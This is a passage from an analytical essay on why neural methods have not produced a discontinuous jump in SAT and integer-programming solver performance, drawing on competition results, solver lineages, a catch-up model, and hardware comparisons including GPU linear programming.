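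MIPLIB also extends the record of integer-programming speed, which stops in 2010 in Bixby's figures. Hans Mittelmann, a mathematician who benchmarks solvers, timed CPLEX, Gurobi and a third commercial solver, Xpress, on 87 problems from the previous edition. Between 2011 and December 2018, on the same hardware, the average time fell from 36.3 to 13.5 seconds counting only the fastest solver on each problem, and from 113.0 to 31.3 seconds counting only the slowest. That is roughly 16 percent a year from better software, far below the yearly doubling in Bixby's data. Two dates can't show how speed changed between them, but they make a deep learning break in commercial solvers before 2019 unlikely.

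### Generated problems

If real problems are scarce, a program could generate artificial ones, much as Go programs produce training games by playing themselves. The simplest method for SAT is to choose clauses at random. With three variables per clause and a little over four clauses per variable, about half of the formulas are satisfiable, and formulas at this ratio are also the hardest for their size.

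Random formulas are very different from industrial ones. In a formula that describes a circuit, the variables form clusters that match the circuit's parts, and a few input variables determine most of the others. CDCL exploits this structure, because a clause learned in one part of the search often applies again later. It can solve some industrial formulas with millions of variables, but it can fail on random unsatisfiable formulas with only several hundred. A network trained on random formulas therefore learns from problems that the usual methods handle badly and few users need to solve.

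A deeper objection applies to all generated problems. In *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020) prove a theorem about programs that produce labelled examples, using the classes NP and coNP. A yes/no problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a program can check quickly, and in coNP if every "no" answer has one. SAT is in NP, with the satisfying assignment as the certificate. It is also NP-complete, so a fast method for SAT would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that NP and coNP differ, which would mean that in every proof system, some unsatisfiable formulas have no short proof of unsatisfiability.

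In the paper, a sampler is a program that makes random choices and outputs an instance of a given problem at a requested size, together with its correct answer. It is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size, and complete if every instance of that size has some chance of appearing. The theorem is that no NP-complete problem has a sampler that is both efficient and complete, unless NP = coNP.

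Suppose SAT had such a sampler. Then every unsatisfiable formula would have a short certificate, namely the random choices that lead the sampler to output it with the label "unsatisfiable". A checker would rerun the sampler with those choices and confirm the result. That would make NP equal coNP, which contradicts the assumption.

The same argument applies to the formulas that an incomplete sampler does produce. The random choices used to generate each formula certify its label, whether "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable", so classifying these formulas is a problem in both NP and coNP. If the two classes differ, such a problem can't be NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as everything in NP. In that case, training and testing a network on efficiently generated examples gives it an easier problem than its designers intended.

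The theorem uses "easier" in a technical sense and sets no limit on how hard the generated problems can be in practice. Suppose a sampler picks two large primes, multiplies them and writes a formula that encodes whether the product has a factor between 2 and some number k. The chosen primes give the answer, but nobody knows a fast way to work it out from the formula alone. The theorem also doesn't measure how much a sampler misses, and one that left out a single formula in a trillion would still be incomplete.

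Yehuda and colleagues also note that the theorem doesn't apply to methods that need no labels, such as reinforcement learning, or to small training sets labelled by slow, exact solvers. They add that many users only need to solve some instances of a problem. For example, one formal version of image matching is NP-complete, but machine learning does very well on real photographs.

Researchers often label problems by running a solver with a time limit, which counts as an efficient sampler. The training set then contains only problems that existing solvers can finish. This is a real restriction, but a network that only guides a search doesn't have to classify problems. Vampire's networks also started from problems the prover could already solve, and they still helped it solve new ones.

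In the paper's experiment, neural networks had to decide whether the results of one database query always fall within the results of another. The researchers labelled a starting set with Vampire, then rewrote each example to make 99 variants with the same answer. The networks reached 94.2 percent accuracy on new examples made the same way. Accuracy dropped on a set of all 537 million pairs of very small queries, where always answering "no" would score above 90 percent. It dropped further on a balanced set of larger queries. The networks had apparently learned a by-product of the rewriting, which the first test could not reveal because its examples were made by the same procedure.

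More recently, researchers have tried to make generated problems more varied. In *Towards Foundation Models for Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (2025), Li, Kulkarni and colleagues had a language model write and modify classes of integer programs, each of which can generate any number of problems. They trained a single network across the classes and reported better results on unseen classes, including MIPLIB problems. The tasks included choosing the variable to branch on and predicting the gap between the optimum with the whole-number condition and the optimum without it. These are only parts of a solver's work, so gains on them need not reduce total solving time by as much.

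### Repeated problems at Google

In *Solving Mixed Integer Programs Using Neural Networks*, Nair, Bartunov and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when networks train on the same kinds of problems a user wants to solve. They used MIPLIB and five sets of problems that each came from a single application, including two sets from Google's production systems. They trained separate networks for MIPLIB and for each of the other sets. In the single-application sets, they used 70 percent of the problems for training and 15 percent for the final test. On MIPLIB, they trained on 825 problems and tested on the 240 benchmark problems.

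Neural Diving, the network that proposes values, leaves SCIP a smaller problem to solve. Neural Branching, the network that guides the branching, imitates strong branching. The baseline was SCIP, tuned for each set by trying 64 combinations of settings.

The table shows PAR-10 scores, which work like PAR-2 except that a failure counts as ten times the limit, here 10,000 seconds. A solver succeeds when the gap between its best solution and its best proven bound falls below a target for that application. The column for learned solvers gives the best result from diving alone, branching alone, or both.

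| Problem set | Tuned SCIP | Best learned version | Learned / SCIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife management (small) | 6.1 | 6.9 | 1.14 |
| Neural network verification | 1,129 | 10.2 | 0.009 |
| Google packing | 77,338 | 70,026 | 0.91 |
| Electric grid | 4,398 | 2,311 | 0.53 |
| Google planning | 42,148 | 48,226 | 1.14 |
| MIPLIB | 32,819 | 27,762 | 0.85 |

Picking the best of three versions after the test makes the learned solvers look better than they are. The version with both networks, for example, did worse than SCIP on MIPLIB. The learned solvers also had graphics processors, which SCIP can't use, though both ran on the same number of ordinary processor cores.

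The hundredfold gain came from the set whose problems were most alike. The task in each was to determine whether the same image-recognition network would change its answer if a picture of a handwritten digit were slightly altered, and only the picture differed between problems. The electric grid problems also shared most of their structure, since the grid stayed fixed while demand varied.

Google's planning problems also came from a single application, but learning didn't help there. They varied more in size than any other single-application set, and only they included whole-number variables that could take more than two values. Either feature could have made learning harder, though the study didn't test this. On the packing problems, the learned solver reached a 10 percent gap more than five times faster than SCIP, but SCIP eventually caught up.

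Results on MIPLIB don't fit well with the idea that learning needs a supply of similar problems. Its training problems came from many different applications, and diving still improved the score by 15 percent, which surprised Nair's team. The team also tried to create similar problems by generating up to 500 variants of each of several unsolved MIPLIB problems, either dropping constraints or fixing variables, and trained a network on each group of variants. This improved on the best known solutions to three problems, although the improvements were tiny, such as from −495 to −497.

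A follow-up, *Learning a Large Neighborhood Search Algorithm for Mixed Integer Programs* (2021), measured only the quality of the solutions found. The method starts from a solution and repeatedly solves again for some of the variables, which a network chooses. Its solutions ended up more than ten times closer to the best known value than SCIP's on Google's planning problems, and nearly a hundred times closer on packing. Choosing the variables at random worked almost as well as using the network on verification and MIPLIB, but the network brought solutions 2 times closer than random choice on planning, 13.9 times closer on packing and 37.8 times closer on the electric grid. On the Google problems, learning helped a good deal with finding solutions, even where it hadn't helped to prove that they were nearly optimal.

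### The planning competition's learning track

The 2023 International Planning Competition ran a track for learning systems. *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (2026) describes the track's ten domains, such as stacking blocks or moving cars by ferry, each with 100 training problems and 90 test problems. The test problems could involve far more objects than the training problems, which makes them hard for general planners and requires learning systems to apply what they learned to larger problems.

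The organisers supplied the training problems without solutions. *Graph Learning for Planning* (2024) notes that entrants had to divide a fixed time limit between solving problems to create training data and training on the results. A team's score therefore depended on how well it used its time as well as on how well its method learned.

In *Return to Tradition*, Chen, Trevizan and Thiébaux (2024) compared a learned method on these ten domains with LAMA, a classical planner that won the planning competition in 2008 and 2011. Their method solved at least as many problems as LAMA in four of the ten domains, and they described it as the first learned method to do that well. If so, the learners that entered the competition did worse against LAMA. The method counted small patterns in a graph of the problem and fitted a simple model to the counts, so it wasn't deep learning. It had up to a hundred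 times fewer parameters than the neural networks it was compared with, which may have been an advantage with 100 training problems per domain.

The 2026 study reports stronger results for a neural method. The method takes the network's preferred action at each step, without any search. It solved all 90 test problems in three domains (block stacking, lift scheduling and one called Spanner), 87 percent in the ferry domain and 73 percent in a transport domain. This is impressive for networks trained on small problems. But block stacking, for instance, has a simple general strategy (unstack everything, then build the towers from the bottom up), so the network had to find a rule that a programmer could write in a few lines.

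### Does a shortage of problems explain the record?

One problem can provide many training examples, so the number of problems matters less than the contrast with photographs suggests. Neural Branching learns from every branch of a search tree, and Vampire's networks learn from every choice of clause. Vampire made its gains on TPTP, a library with far fewer problems than ImageNet had photographs.

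How closely the training problems resemble the test problems matters more than how many there are. Vampire's networks usually made the prover worse on collections they hadn't trained on, and Nair's largest gain came from nearly identical problems. This explains quite well why learned methods could succeed inside one application and have little effect in competitions whose problems are chosen for variety.

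But a matching distribution isn't enough by itself, as Google's planning problems show. In image recognition, the ImageNet photographs made the jump in accuracy possible, but it also took a method that could use them. Every entrant in the 2012 contest had the same photographs, and AlexNet still won by a wide margin.

The evidence from integer programming also has an important gap, because Nair's team had no access to the internals of commercial solvers and couldn't build its networks into them. The team combined Neural Diving with Gurobi on two problem sets and got within 1 percent of the best known solutions 3 to 3.6 times faster than Gurobi alone, but it spread the work over as many as 100 machines. The main results are all gains over SCIP, which is considerably slower than the commercial solvers. The networks may therefore have learned some things that commercial developers had already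 built by hand.

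## Had decades of engineering left newcomers too far behind?

Anyone can read the winning SAT solver's code and enter a modified copy the next year, whereas the code of commercial integer programming solvers is secret. This may be another reason SAT had no deep learning break. Each winner could build on earlier winners' work, so a new approach had to beat the combined effort of many teams, while a small change to the old approach only had to beat last year's result.

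The competition's rules encourage this. Main-track entrants have to publish their source code and describe their methods, and exact scoring makes a gain of even a few problems visible. The early competitions did not require published code. Limmat, the 2002 winner, followed the ideas in Chaff without access to Chaff's code.

### Who built on whose code

Niklas Eén and Niklas Sörensson released MiniSat in 2003, and it became the starting point for many later solvers. The SAT Museum papers and *SAT Competition 2020* (Froleyks, Heule and colleagues, 2021) trace the ancestry of most competition winners up to 2022. Later winners' names usually indicate which solvers they are based on.

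| Year | Main winner | Where the code came from |
|---|---|---|
| 2005, 2006, 2008 | MiniSat | Eén and Sörensson (in 2005 with a separate simplifier) |
| 2007 | Rsat | Neither history names an ancestor |
| 2009, 2013, 2014 | PrecoSAT, then Lingeling | Biere |
| 2010 | CryptoMiniSat | MiniSat |
| 2011, 2012 | Glucose | MiniSat |
| 2015 | abcdSAT | Lingeling simplifies the formula, Glucose searches |
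| 2016–2019 | MapleSAT series | MiniSat, through intermediate solvers |
| 2020 | Kissat | Biere's rewrite of his own CaDiCaL |
| 2021, 2022 | Two Kissat variants | The previous year's winner |
| 2023 | SBVA-CaDiCaL | CaDiCaL |
| 2024–2026 | Kissat and two variants | Kissat |

Apart from Rsat, every main winner for 22 years seems to come from MiniSat or from a solver by Biere. The two histories differ on whether MapleSAT came from Glucose (Biere and colleagues) or from another MiniSat descendant (Froleyks and colleagues), but it traces back to MiniSat either way.

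Different people wrote each of the four winning versions in the MapleSAT series, and their refinements accumulated. The 2017 team added a way to shorten learned clauses, the 2018 team changed how far the solver backtracks after some conflicts, and the 2019 team used hashing to spot clauses that the solver kept relearning. By 2020, 13 of the 18 teams in the main and planning tracks entered at least one solver built on Maple code.

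Kissat then took over. Heule, Iser and colleagues (2024) report in *SAT Competition 2024* that second place on satisfiable problems went to BreakID-Kissat, which pairs Kissat with a symmetry-breaking tool. Codel and colleagues plot 22 sequential solvers in their 2025 results. Fourteen have Kissat or CaDiCaL in their names, and four more have names that look like abbreviations of one or the other. Pollitt, Fleury and colleagues also describe how they brought Kissat's improvements back into CaDiCaL, which has more features and suits applications that call a solver repeatedly.

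In July 2026 the SAT Competition gave Biere an Open Source Contribution Award for solvers whose code has "formed the basis of many SAT Competition winners", according to the citation in University of Freiburg's *FLoC 2026 Olympics Medals* (2026).

But public code also helps newcomers who want to change only part of a solver. In 2009 the competition introduced a track for small modifications of MiniSat. By 2020 the base was Glucose 3, and an entry could differ from it by at most 1,000 characters. Froleyks and colleagues note that several past advances needed only changes of this size. Someone with a good idea for choosing variables can therefore start from a state-of-the-art solver right away.

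Most learned guidance entered this way, including NeuroBack and Vampire's networks. Language models can also start from an existing solver's code, as in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025), which uses 2024 competition solvers. The accumulated engineering is a serious obstacle only to methods that would replace the search, such as a network that outputs an assignment directly from a formula.

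### An incumbent's curve and a newcomer's

A simple model shows what an engineering lead does to such a method. Suppose the incumbent's performance, measured for instance by speed on a fixed set of problems, is A at the start and grows by a factor a every year. The newcomer starts at B, which is much smaller, and grows by a factor b. Everyone uses whichever is better, so the frontier after t years is the maximum of A·aᵗ and B·bᵗ. The newcomer catches up when the two are equal, which gives

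t = ln(A/B) / ln(b/a).

If the incumbent improves by 10 percent a year, and the newcomer starts at one thousandth of its level and doubles every year, the newcomer catches up after about 11.6 years, or ln(1000) / ln(2/1.1). A newcomer that appeared at the start of 2012 would catch up in the middle of 2023.

| Year | Incumbent | Newcomer | Frontier | Frontier's gain over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
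| 0 | 1.00 | 0.001 | 1.00 | |
| 5 | 1.61 | 0.03 | 1.61 | 10% |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.02 | 2.59 | 10% |
| 11 | 2.85 | 2.05 | 2.85 | 10% |
| 12 | 3.14 | 4.10 | 4.10 | 44% |
| 13 | 3.45 | 8.19 | 8.19 | 100% |

For eleven years, the newcomer would improve two-thousandfold without affecting the frontier, so anyone who watched only the frontier would see nothing unusual. When the curves cross, the frontier starts to rise faster but does not jump, because the two methods are equally good at that moment.

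A yearly contest would still record what looks like a small jump. The 44 percent gain in year 12 equals 3.8 years of progress at the old rate, and the doubling in year 13 equals 7.3 years. Subtracting the year that passed, as AI Impacts does, leaves discontinuities of 2.8 and 6.3 years. Neither reaches ten years, and no later year could exceed 6.3 against the old trend, since the newcomer only doubles each year.

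A real jump happens only when a newcomer's first public result is already above the frontier. If its developers kept the same newcomer to themselves until year 14, it would then be 4.3 times as good as the incumbent, and the frontier would gain about 15 years of progress in a day. The same thing happens without secrecy if nobody thinks to try an existing method on the problem until the method is already good enough to beat the incumbent.

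In this model, the incumbent's lead matters less than the newcomer's rate of improvement. If the newcomer doubles every year, making the lead ten times larger adds only 3.9 years to the time it needs to catch up. A newcomer that improved by 20 percent a year would need 79 years to close the thousandfold gap. Decades of engineering can therefore explain a delay of about a decade against a fast-improving rival, but a much longer delay only if the rival improves slowly.

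In practice, rates of improvement change, and performance isn't a single number. A newcomer may win on one family of problems years before it wins on average, as the Google results suggest for integer programming. To tell whether a neural method is catching up in SAT, someone would need to test successive versions on the same problems, including the versions that lose. The SAT Museum can't be used for this because it collects mainly winners.

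### Strong incumbents in vision and speech

Image recognition and speech recognition also had strong incumbents in 2010. The leading image programs relied on hand-designed features. A typical program measured the directions of edges in small patches of a photograph, summarised the measurements as a long list of numbers and passed the list to a fairly simple classifier. Researchers had been refining these features for more than a decade.

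The best error rate in the ImageNet contest was 28.2 percent in 2010, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, and about 25.8 percent in 2011. AlexNet got 16.4 percent in 2012, according to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*. A version trained on additional photographs got 15.3 percent. The error rate had fallen 2.4 points the year before, so AlexNet's 9.4-point drop equaled 3.9 years of progress at that rate, a discontinuity of about three years. By this rough estimate, AlexNet's jump was no larger than SAT's step of about four years in 2020.

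After 2020 the SAT winners went back to gaining a few problems a year, while image recognition kept improving quickly after its break. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) examined 124 image models and estimated that better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given accuracy every nine months, with a range of 4 to 25 months. The baseline is AlexNet, so the estimate covers the rate of progress after the break but not the break itself.

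This looks a lot like the two-curve model after the crossing. The newcomer's earlier curve also existed, but the ImageNet results before 2012 did not show it. Yann LeCun's group had trained a network to read handwritten digits by 1989. Erdil and Besiroglu describe an experiment in which Andrej Karpathy added later techniques to that network and cut its error by more than half without extra data or computation. By 2012, neural networks for images had thus been improving for over twenty years.

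Speech recognition went differently because the deep learning systems kept most of the existing design. Since the 1970s, researchers had modelled speech with hidden Markov models, which represent an utterance as a sequence of unseen states, each lasting a few hundredths of a second. The recogniser searched for the sequence that best explained the sound. Another statistical component, usually a mixture of bell curves, scored how well each slice of sound matched each state.

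In 2011 Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu replaced that scoring component with a deep network and kept the hidden Markov model. On a standard test of telephone conversations, the share of words the system got wrong fell from 27.4 to 18.5 percent, a drop of about a third. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues noted in a 2012 review that the network had used 309 hours of training speech, while an older system had needed 2,000 hours, over six times as much, to reach 18.6 percent.

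These cases are strong evidence that engineering effort is not the whole explanation. Hidden Markov models had a longer history in speech than CDCL had in SAT, and speech researchers also competed on shared test sets. Neural networks still replaced the old scoring component, and the earlier work helped them because they could be added to a working system. Newcomers to SAT and theorem proving could also build on working systems, but networks have improved the strongest complete solvers much less.

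Newcomers displaced the incumbents in both contrast cases, so these cases can show that long engineering effort doesn't guarantee that incumbents will hold out, but not how often it delays a rival. A list of fields whose incumbents did hold out would look less encouraging for newcomers.

So engineering effort probably explains why methods that discard the existing solver have not been among the winners. It also explains part of why add-ons gain so little, since a good hand-written rule may already capture most of what a network could learn. It doesn't explain why people found good rules for choosing SAT variables but not for recognising leopards.

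### Effort already spent and room left to improve

The amount of work people have put into a method is a poor guide to how much better it could get. In image recognition, human accuracy provided a reference for how much programs could improve. AI Impacts reports that the better of two human annotators got 5.1 percent of ImageNet photographs wrong, so programs that got 25 percent wrong in 2011 had a long way to go. SAT solving has no such reference, because nobody can solve industrial SAT formulas by hand.

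Competition data offer a partial substitute, the virtual best solver, which is an imaginary program that picks the fastest entrant for each problem. In the main track in 2020, the best single solver solved 264 of the 400 problems, with a PAR-2 of 3,926 seconds. The virtual best solver, drawing on 48 entries, solved 316, with a PAR-2 of 2,431 seconds. On one family of timetabling problems, the best single solver came 41st.

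The 52 extra problems overstate what a real program could gain by combining the entrants, because it wouldn't know in advance which solver to pick. Froleyks and colleagues calculated that, within the same 5,000 seconds, running the best pair of solvers for 2,500 seconds each would have solved 278 problems, and the best schedule they found would have solved 286. They chose both schedules after seeing the results, so even these numbers are optimistic. Part of the gap is also luck, since taking the fastest of 48 attempts favors whichever solver happened to guess well.

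But ordinary development could have closed some of the gap. In the SAT Museum's reruns of the same 400 problems, the 2022 winner solves 29 more than the 2020 winner. That is more than half the size of the gap, though developers had two years to tune their solvers on those problems.

Related problems show similar gaps. *Model Counting in the Wild* (2024) tests programs that count how many assignments satisfy a formula. Together, as a virtual best solver, the programs handle nearly all the test problems, but no single program does. *Can LLMs Build a MaxSAT Solver from Papers?* (2026) shows why such gaps are hard to close. One configuration of CoreForge, its solver built by a language model, added integer programming and solved 14 problems that the basic version missed. But it failed on 20 that the basic version solved, mostly because the added step took too long on large formulas.

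Learning to choose among solvers may be a better way to use the remaining room for improvement than learning to guide a solver's search. For the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, *Graph Neural Network-based Algorithm Selection for the Traveling Salesman Problem* (2026) trained networks to choose a solver for each problem. With a 10-second limit, the best network closed about 73 percent of the gap in solution quality between the best single solver and a perfect choice for every problem. With a 60-second limit and solvers scored by rank, a network closed 48 percent of the gap.

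A selector of this kind could not have won the SAT Competition's main track in 2020, because the organisers wanted people to write new solvers and barred entrants from combining solvers by different teams. The rule does not seem to have hidden a success for learning, since a separate track accepted such combinations and its top-ranked solvers that year were the same as in the main track.

A more basic weakness of the virtual best solver as a measure of room for improvement is that it counts only what existing entrants can do. In 2020, there were 84 problems that none of the 48 entries solved, and an approach nobody had entered might have solved many of them. Likewise, an ideal choice among the 2011 ImageNet entrants would still have been limited to hand-built features.

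Proofs could give a more direct measure for unsatisfiable formulas, because a checker can work backwards from the contradiction to find which learned clauses it depends on. Suppose a solver learned 10 million clauses and the contradiction depends on only 500,000. A perfect guide that skipped the others would have cut the number of learned clauses by a factor of 20, and possibly more, because a different proof might be shorter still. This factor estimates how large N/M could get in the break-even formula. Tracking it across the winners of the past decade would show whether their searches had become less wasteful, and so whether better guidance still had much to offer.

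## Was progress tied to hardware that neural networks did not use?

Neural networks could read handwritten digits in 1989, but none won the ImageNet contest until 2012, and hardware was part of what changed in between. AlexNet, the 2012 winner, was trained for five to six days on two graphics cards made for video games. Later networks used more and faster cards, and companies spent far more on each training run. SAT solvers ran on ordinary processors, which were speeding up much more slowly at any single task. This difference in hardware might explain the difference in progress.

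### Why CDCL runs best on an ordinary processor

An ordinary processor has a few complex cores, each designed to run one sequence of instructions as quickly as possible. A graphics processor has thousands of simple cores. On Nvidia's chips, threads run in groups of 32 that carry out the same instruction at once, and while one group waits hundreds of clock cycles for data from memory, the chip runs another. So a graphics processor is fast only when it has a lot of independent, uniform work.

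Neural networks suit this kind of chip because each layer multiplies a table of weights by a list of inputs, and every output is a separate sum of products. The chip can compute thousands of these sums at once, using data stored in order in memory.

CDCL solvers spend most of their time on propagation, working out the values that earlier choices force. In the earlier four-variable formula, the guess about d forced the value of a, which forced the value of b, so a second core could not have worked out b until the first had worked out a. Working several guesses ahead is also hard, because each conflict adds a clause that can change the next guess.

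Chaff's method for finding forced values, known as watched literals, makes matters worse for graphics processors. A literal is a variable or its negation. A clause with 100 literals can't force anything until 99 of them are false, so the solver watches two that are not yet false and ignores the clause until one of them becomes false. It then looks for a replacement and moves the clause to the list of clauses watched through that literal. This saves a lot of work, but what is left is mostly memory access at unpredictable locations, with very little arithmetic. Threads that have to run in step would spend much of their time waiting for each other.

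Researchers have tried using graphics processors anyway. *A Review of Literature on Parallel Constraint Solving* (2018) describes a 2015 experiment in which Dal Palù and colleagues ran propagation about ten times faster on a graphics processor than on the host machine. The speed-up became negligible when they added watched literals. According to *GpuShareSat* (2020), each thread on a graphics processor also has too little memory to run its own search on a large formula.

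In *SAT Sampling at Scale via GPU-based Boolean Constraint Propagation* (2026), Nadel, Shalmon and Strichman surveyed later attempts and found no report of propagation on a graphics processor beating watched literals on a CPU. Some groups have dropped propagation altogether. The solvers in *Massively Parallel Continuous Local Search for Hybrid SAT Solving on GPUs* (2023) and *TurboSAT* (2025) replace true and false with a continuous range of numbers and follow gradients, much as neural network training does. This method suits graphics processors and can find solutions, but it can't prove that none exists. TurboSAT also relies on an ordinary CDCL solver to complete its best partial assignments.

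Nadel and colleagues found a task where graphics processors do help. Chip designers test circuits on many random inputs that meet given constraints, so they need thousands of different solutions to one formula. Their program propagates up to about 100,000 partial assignments at once. It replaces watched literals with two numbers per clause, a count of the literals that are not yet false and the sum of their index numbers. Every update subtracts 1 from the count and the false literal's index number from the sum. A clause with literals 2, 9 and 12 starts with a count of 3 and a sum of 23. If literals 9 and 2 become false, the count falls to 1 and the sum to 12, so the program can identify literal 12 as the one that must be true without reading the clause.

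On one graphics card, the program produced solutions 83 to 1,571 times faster on average than CMSGen, a CDCL-based sampler, did on one CPU core, depending on the group of circuits. It gets this speed by not learning clauses and by discarding any attempt that reaches a conflict. It was slower than CMSGen on five problems, where at most 0.41 percent of its attempts succeeded and CMSGen's learned clauses outweighed the program's speed advantage. Hard competition formulas are usually at least as difficult for the program, since random attempts almost never succeed on them.

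### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) introduced the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, even though it isn't better than the alternatives. Neural networks are her main example of an idea that lost for decades and then won. The algorithm for training them was known by the 1980s, but it ran poorly on the computers of the time and became practical only on chips developed for video games. She also argues that specialised chips make it increasingly expensive to pursue ideas that don't fit them.

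For SAT, this could mean that CDCL won because it suited ordinary processors, and that some rival suited to graphics processors never got a fair trial. This is difficult to test because nobody can say how good a method would have been on hardware that doesn't exist, or with 20 years of engineering that nobody did. It is easier to measure how much of the improvement in solvers came from faster machines.

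### Old solvers on new machines, and the reverse

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran old solvers (1996–2003) on a 2019 computer and new solvers (2016–2019) on a 1999 computer. The 1999 computer had a 467 MHz Pentium III processor, and the 2019 computer ran at 3 GHz. Each solver attempted 200 problems, with a limit of 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory per problem. The table shows how many each solver finished.

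| Solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSAT (2019) | 77 | 195 |

The new solvers on the old computer solved 94 problems on average, and the old solvers on the new computer solved 80. Each group solved 124 in total, counting every problem that at least one of its solvers solved. Fichte and colleagues conclude that better algorithms mattered at least as much as better hardware.

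Hardware and software progress also reinforced each other. Old solvers on the old computer solved an average of 53 problems. New hardware alone added 27 and new software alone added 41, but both together added 138. MapleSAT did worst of the three new solvers on the old computer and best on the new one. Fichte's team had no firm explanation but suspected that MapleSAT's developers had tuned it closely to modern machines.

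The choice of problems probably helped both the newer and the older solvers. Developers had widely used this set for tuning, which favors the newer solvers. But the researchers also avoided recent competition problems because many were too large for the 1999 computer. Even on a 2016 machine, Grasp solved very few of the SAT Museum's 2022 problems, so the old solvers would have done badly on problems like these.

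Faster hardware does little for a weak algorithm. A plain backtracking solver by Donald Knuth, with no clause learning, solved 6 problems on the old computer and 4 on the new one. If every extra variable doubles the search time, a machine that is 20 times faster can handle only about four more variables in the same time.

### Hardware and algorithms in linear and integer programming

Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) made the same kind of comparison for commercial optimisation software in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*. They ran the best of several solvers from around 2001 and the best of several from around 2020 on the same modern computer. To estimate the effect of hardware, they ran an old program on both an 870 MHz Pentium III and the modern machine.

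| | Hardware | Algorithms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | 20× | 9× | 180× |
| Integer programming | 20× | 50× | 1,000× |

Hardware contributed a speedup of about 16 percent a year. Algorithms for integer programming improved by 22 percent a year, somewhat more than the 16 percent a year in Mittelmann's timings of commercial solvers between 2011 and 2018.

These averages cover only problems that both generations could solve within a day, including 105 of the 339 integer programs. Even on the modern computer, the old solvers could not solve 149 of the 240 problems in the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark set within a day. The new solvers took 104 seconds on average for those 149. More computing power would not have helped the old solvers much, since only 14 problems took them between 2 and 24 hours. Koch and colleagues conclude that faster machines mostly save time on problems that solvers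 can already handle, while new algorithms make new problems solvable. They also warn that developers had tuned the newer solvers on MIPLIB problems.

So steady hardware growth contributed a steady part of the total speed-up. But the algorithms improved fairly steadily too, and hardware can't directly explain that, because Koch's team ran both generations on one machine. The SAT Museum's smooth curve from 2012 to 2019 also comes entirely from software. Faster hardware might still have helped indirectly by letting developers test more ideas each year, but neither study measured this. Averaging also hides some unevenness. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) attributes the smooth record in integer programming partly to combining many problems of varying difficulty.

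### How computing power turns into a straight line

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) related performance to computing power in five fields outside solvers. Elo is a rating scale for playing strength, and a player rated 200 points higher than an opponent wins about three quarters of the game points.

| Field | Growth in computing power per year | Gain from ten times more computing power | Variation in performance explained |
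|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 38% | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 95% | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Weather forecasts | about 50% | error 0.3°F smaller | 73–94% |
| Protein folding | 145% | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 70% | success rate up 43 percentage points | 85% |

In all five, each fixed gain in performance required multiplying computing power by the same factor, so performance rises in a straight line when computing power grows by a constant percentage each year. The computing power used by chess programs grew by about 38% a year, or 0.14 factors of ten. At 242 Elo points per factor of ten, that predicts a gain of 34 points a year. The actual average was 37.6.

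By the same arithmetic, a Go team that used 100 times more computing power than its predecessor would gain about 490 points at once, nearly six years of progress at the field's average of 84 points a year. SAT Competition entrants can't do this, because everyone in the main track gets the same machine and time limit.

The percentages in the last column overstate how much we know about causes. Computing power and algorithms both improve over time, so computing power will seem to explain gains that came from better algorithms. Thompson and colleagues rely on engineering evidence instead, such as tests at the US weather agency in which forecasts improve when the model runs for longer. That evidence is convincing for weather, but the protein-folding estimate rests on five systems, including both versions of DeepMind's AlphaFold, which differed from earlier systems in much more than computing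 power. The oil figures come from one company, after the researchers dropped three others that had too little data or data they did not trust.

### Linear programming moves to graphics processors

Linear programming is a natural test because a method that suits graphics processors has recently appeared. The task is to choose numbers x that minimise a cost c·x subject to the constraints Ax = b and x ≥ 0, where A is a table of coefficients. The classical simplex method moves from corner to corner of the region the constraints allow. Barrier methods move through the interior and solve a large system of equations at every step. Both are hard to split into thousands of equal pieces. Koch and colleagues reported that none of the leading solvers used graphics processors in 2020. They considered these processors suited to dense tables of numbers, whereas the tables in real problems are almost entirely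 zeros.

PDLP, which researchers at Google introduced in 2021, avoids solving equations. It keeps a trial solution x and a list of prices y, one for each constraint, and alternates between two updates:

x′ = max(0, x − τ(c − Aᵀy))

y′ = y + σ(b − A(2x′ − x))

Here τ and σ are step sizes and Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. The first update lowers the cost at current prices, and the second adjusts the price of any constraint that x does not yet satisfy. The only operation that takes much computation is multiplying A or Aᵀ by a list of numbers, and each row is an independent sum. First-order methods like this one take many steps that each need little computation, and they approach an exact answer slowly.

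Newer versions run on graphics processors. *H-PDLP* (2026) compares one of them with the commercial solver Gurobi and with Google's PDLP, both on ordinary processors. The table shows average times in seconds on 49 benchmark problems collected by Mittelmann, with less weight given to extreme cases. Presolve is a step that simplifies the problem before the main method starts.

| Solver | Solved, no presolve | Time | Solved, presolve | Time |
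|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi barrier (ordinary processor) | 42 | 90.7 | 45 | 50.4 |
| Google's PDLP (ordinary processor) | 40 | 334.1 | 43 | 275.6 |
| H-PDLP, error 1 in 10,000 (graphics processor) | 49 | 10.7 | 49 | 6.7 |
| H-PDLP, error 1 in 100 million (graphics processor) | 45 | 39.0 | 47 | 22.3 |

The low-accuracy version was about eight times faster than Gurobi's barrier method, and the high-accuracy version was a little over twice as fast. On a second set of 383 problems, made by dropping the whole-number condition from MIPLIB problems, the low-accuracy version solved all of them in 1.9 seconds on average without presolve, and H-PDLP solved 379 at high accuracy. Gurobi's barrier method solved 361 in 13.8 seconds.

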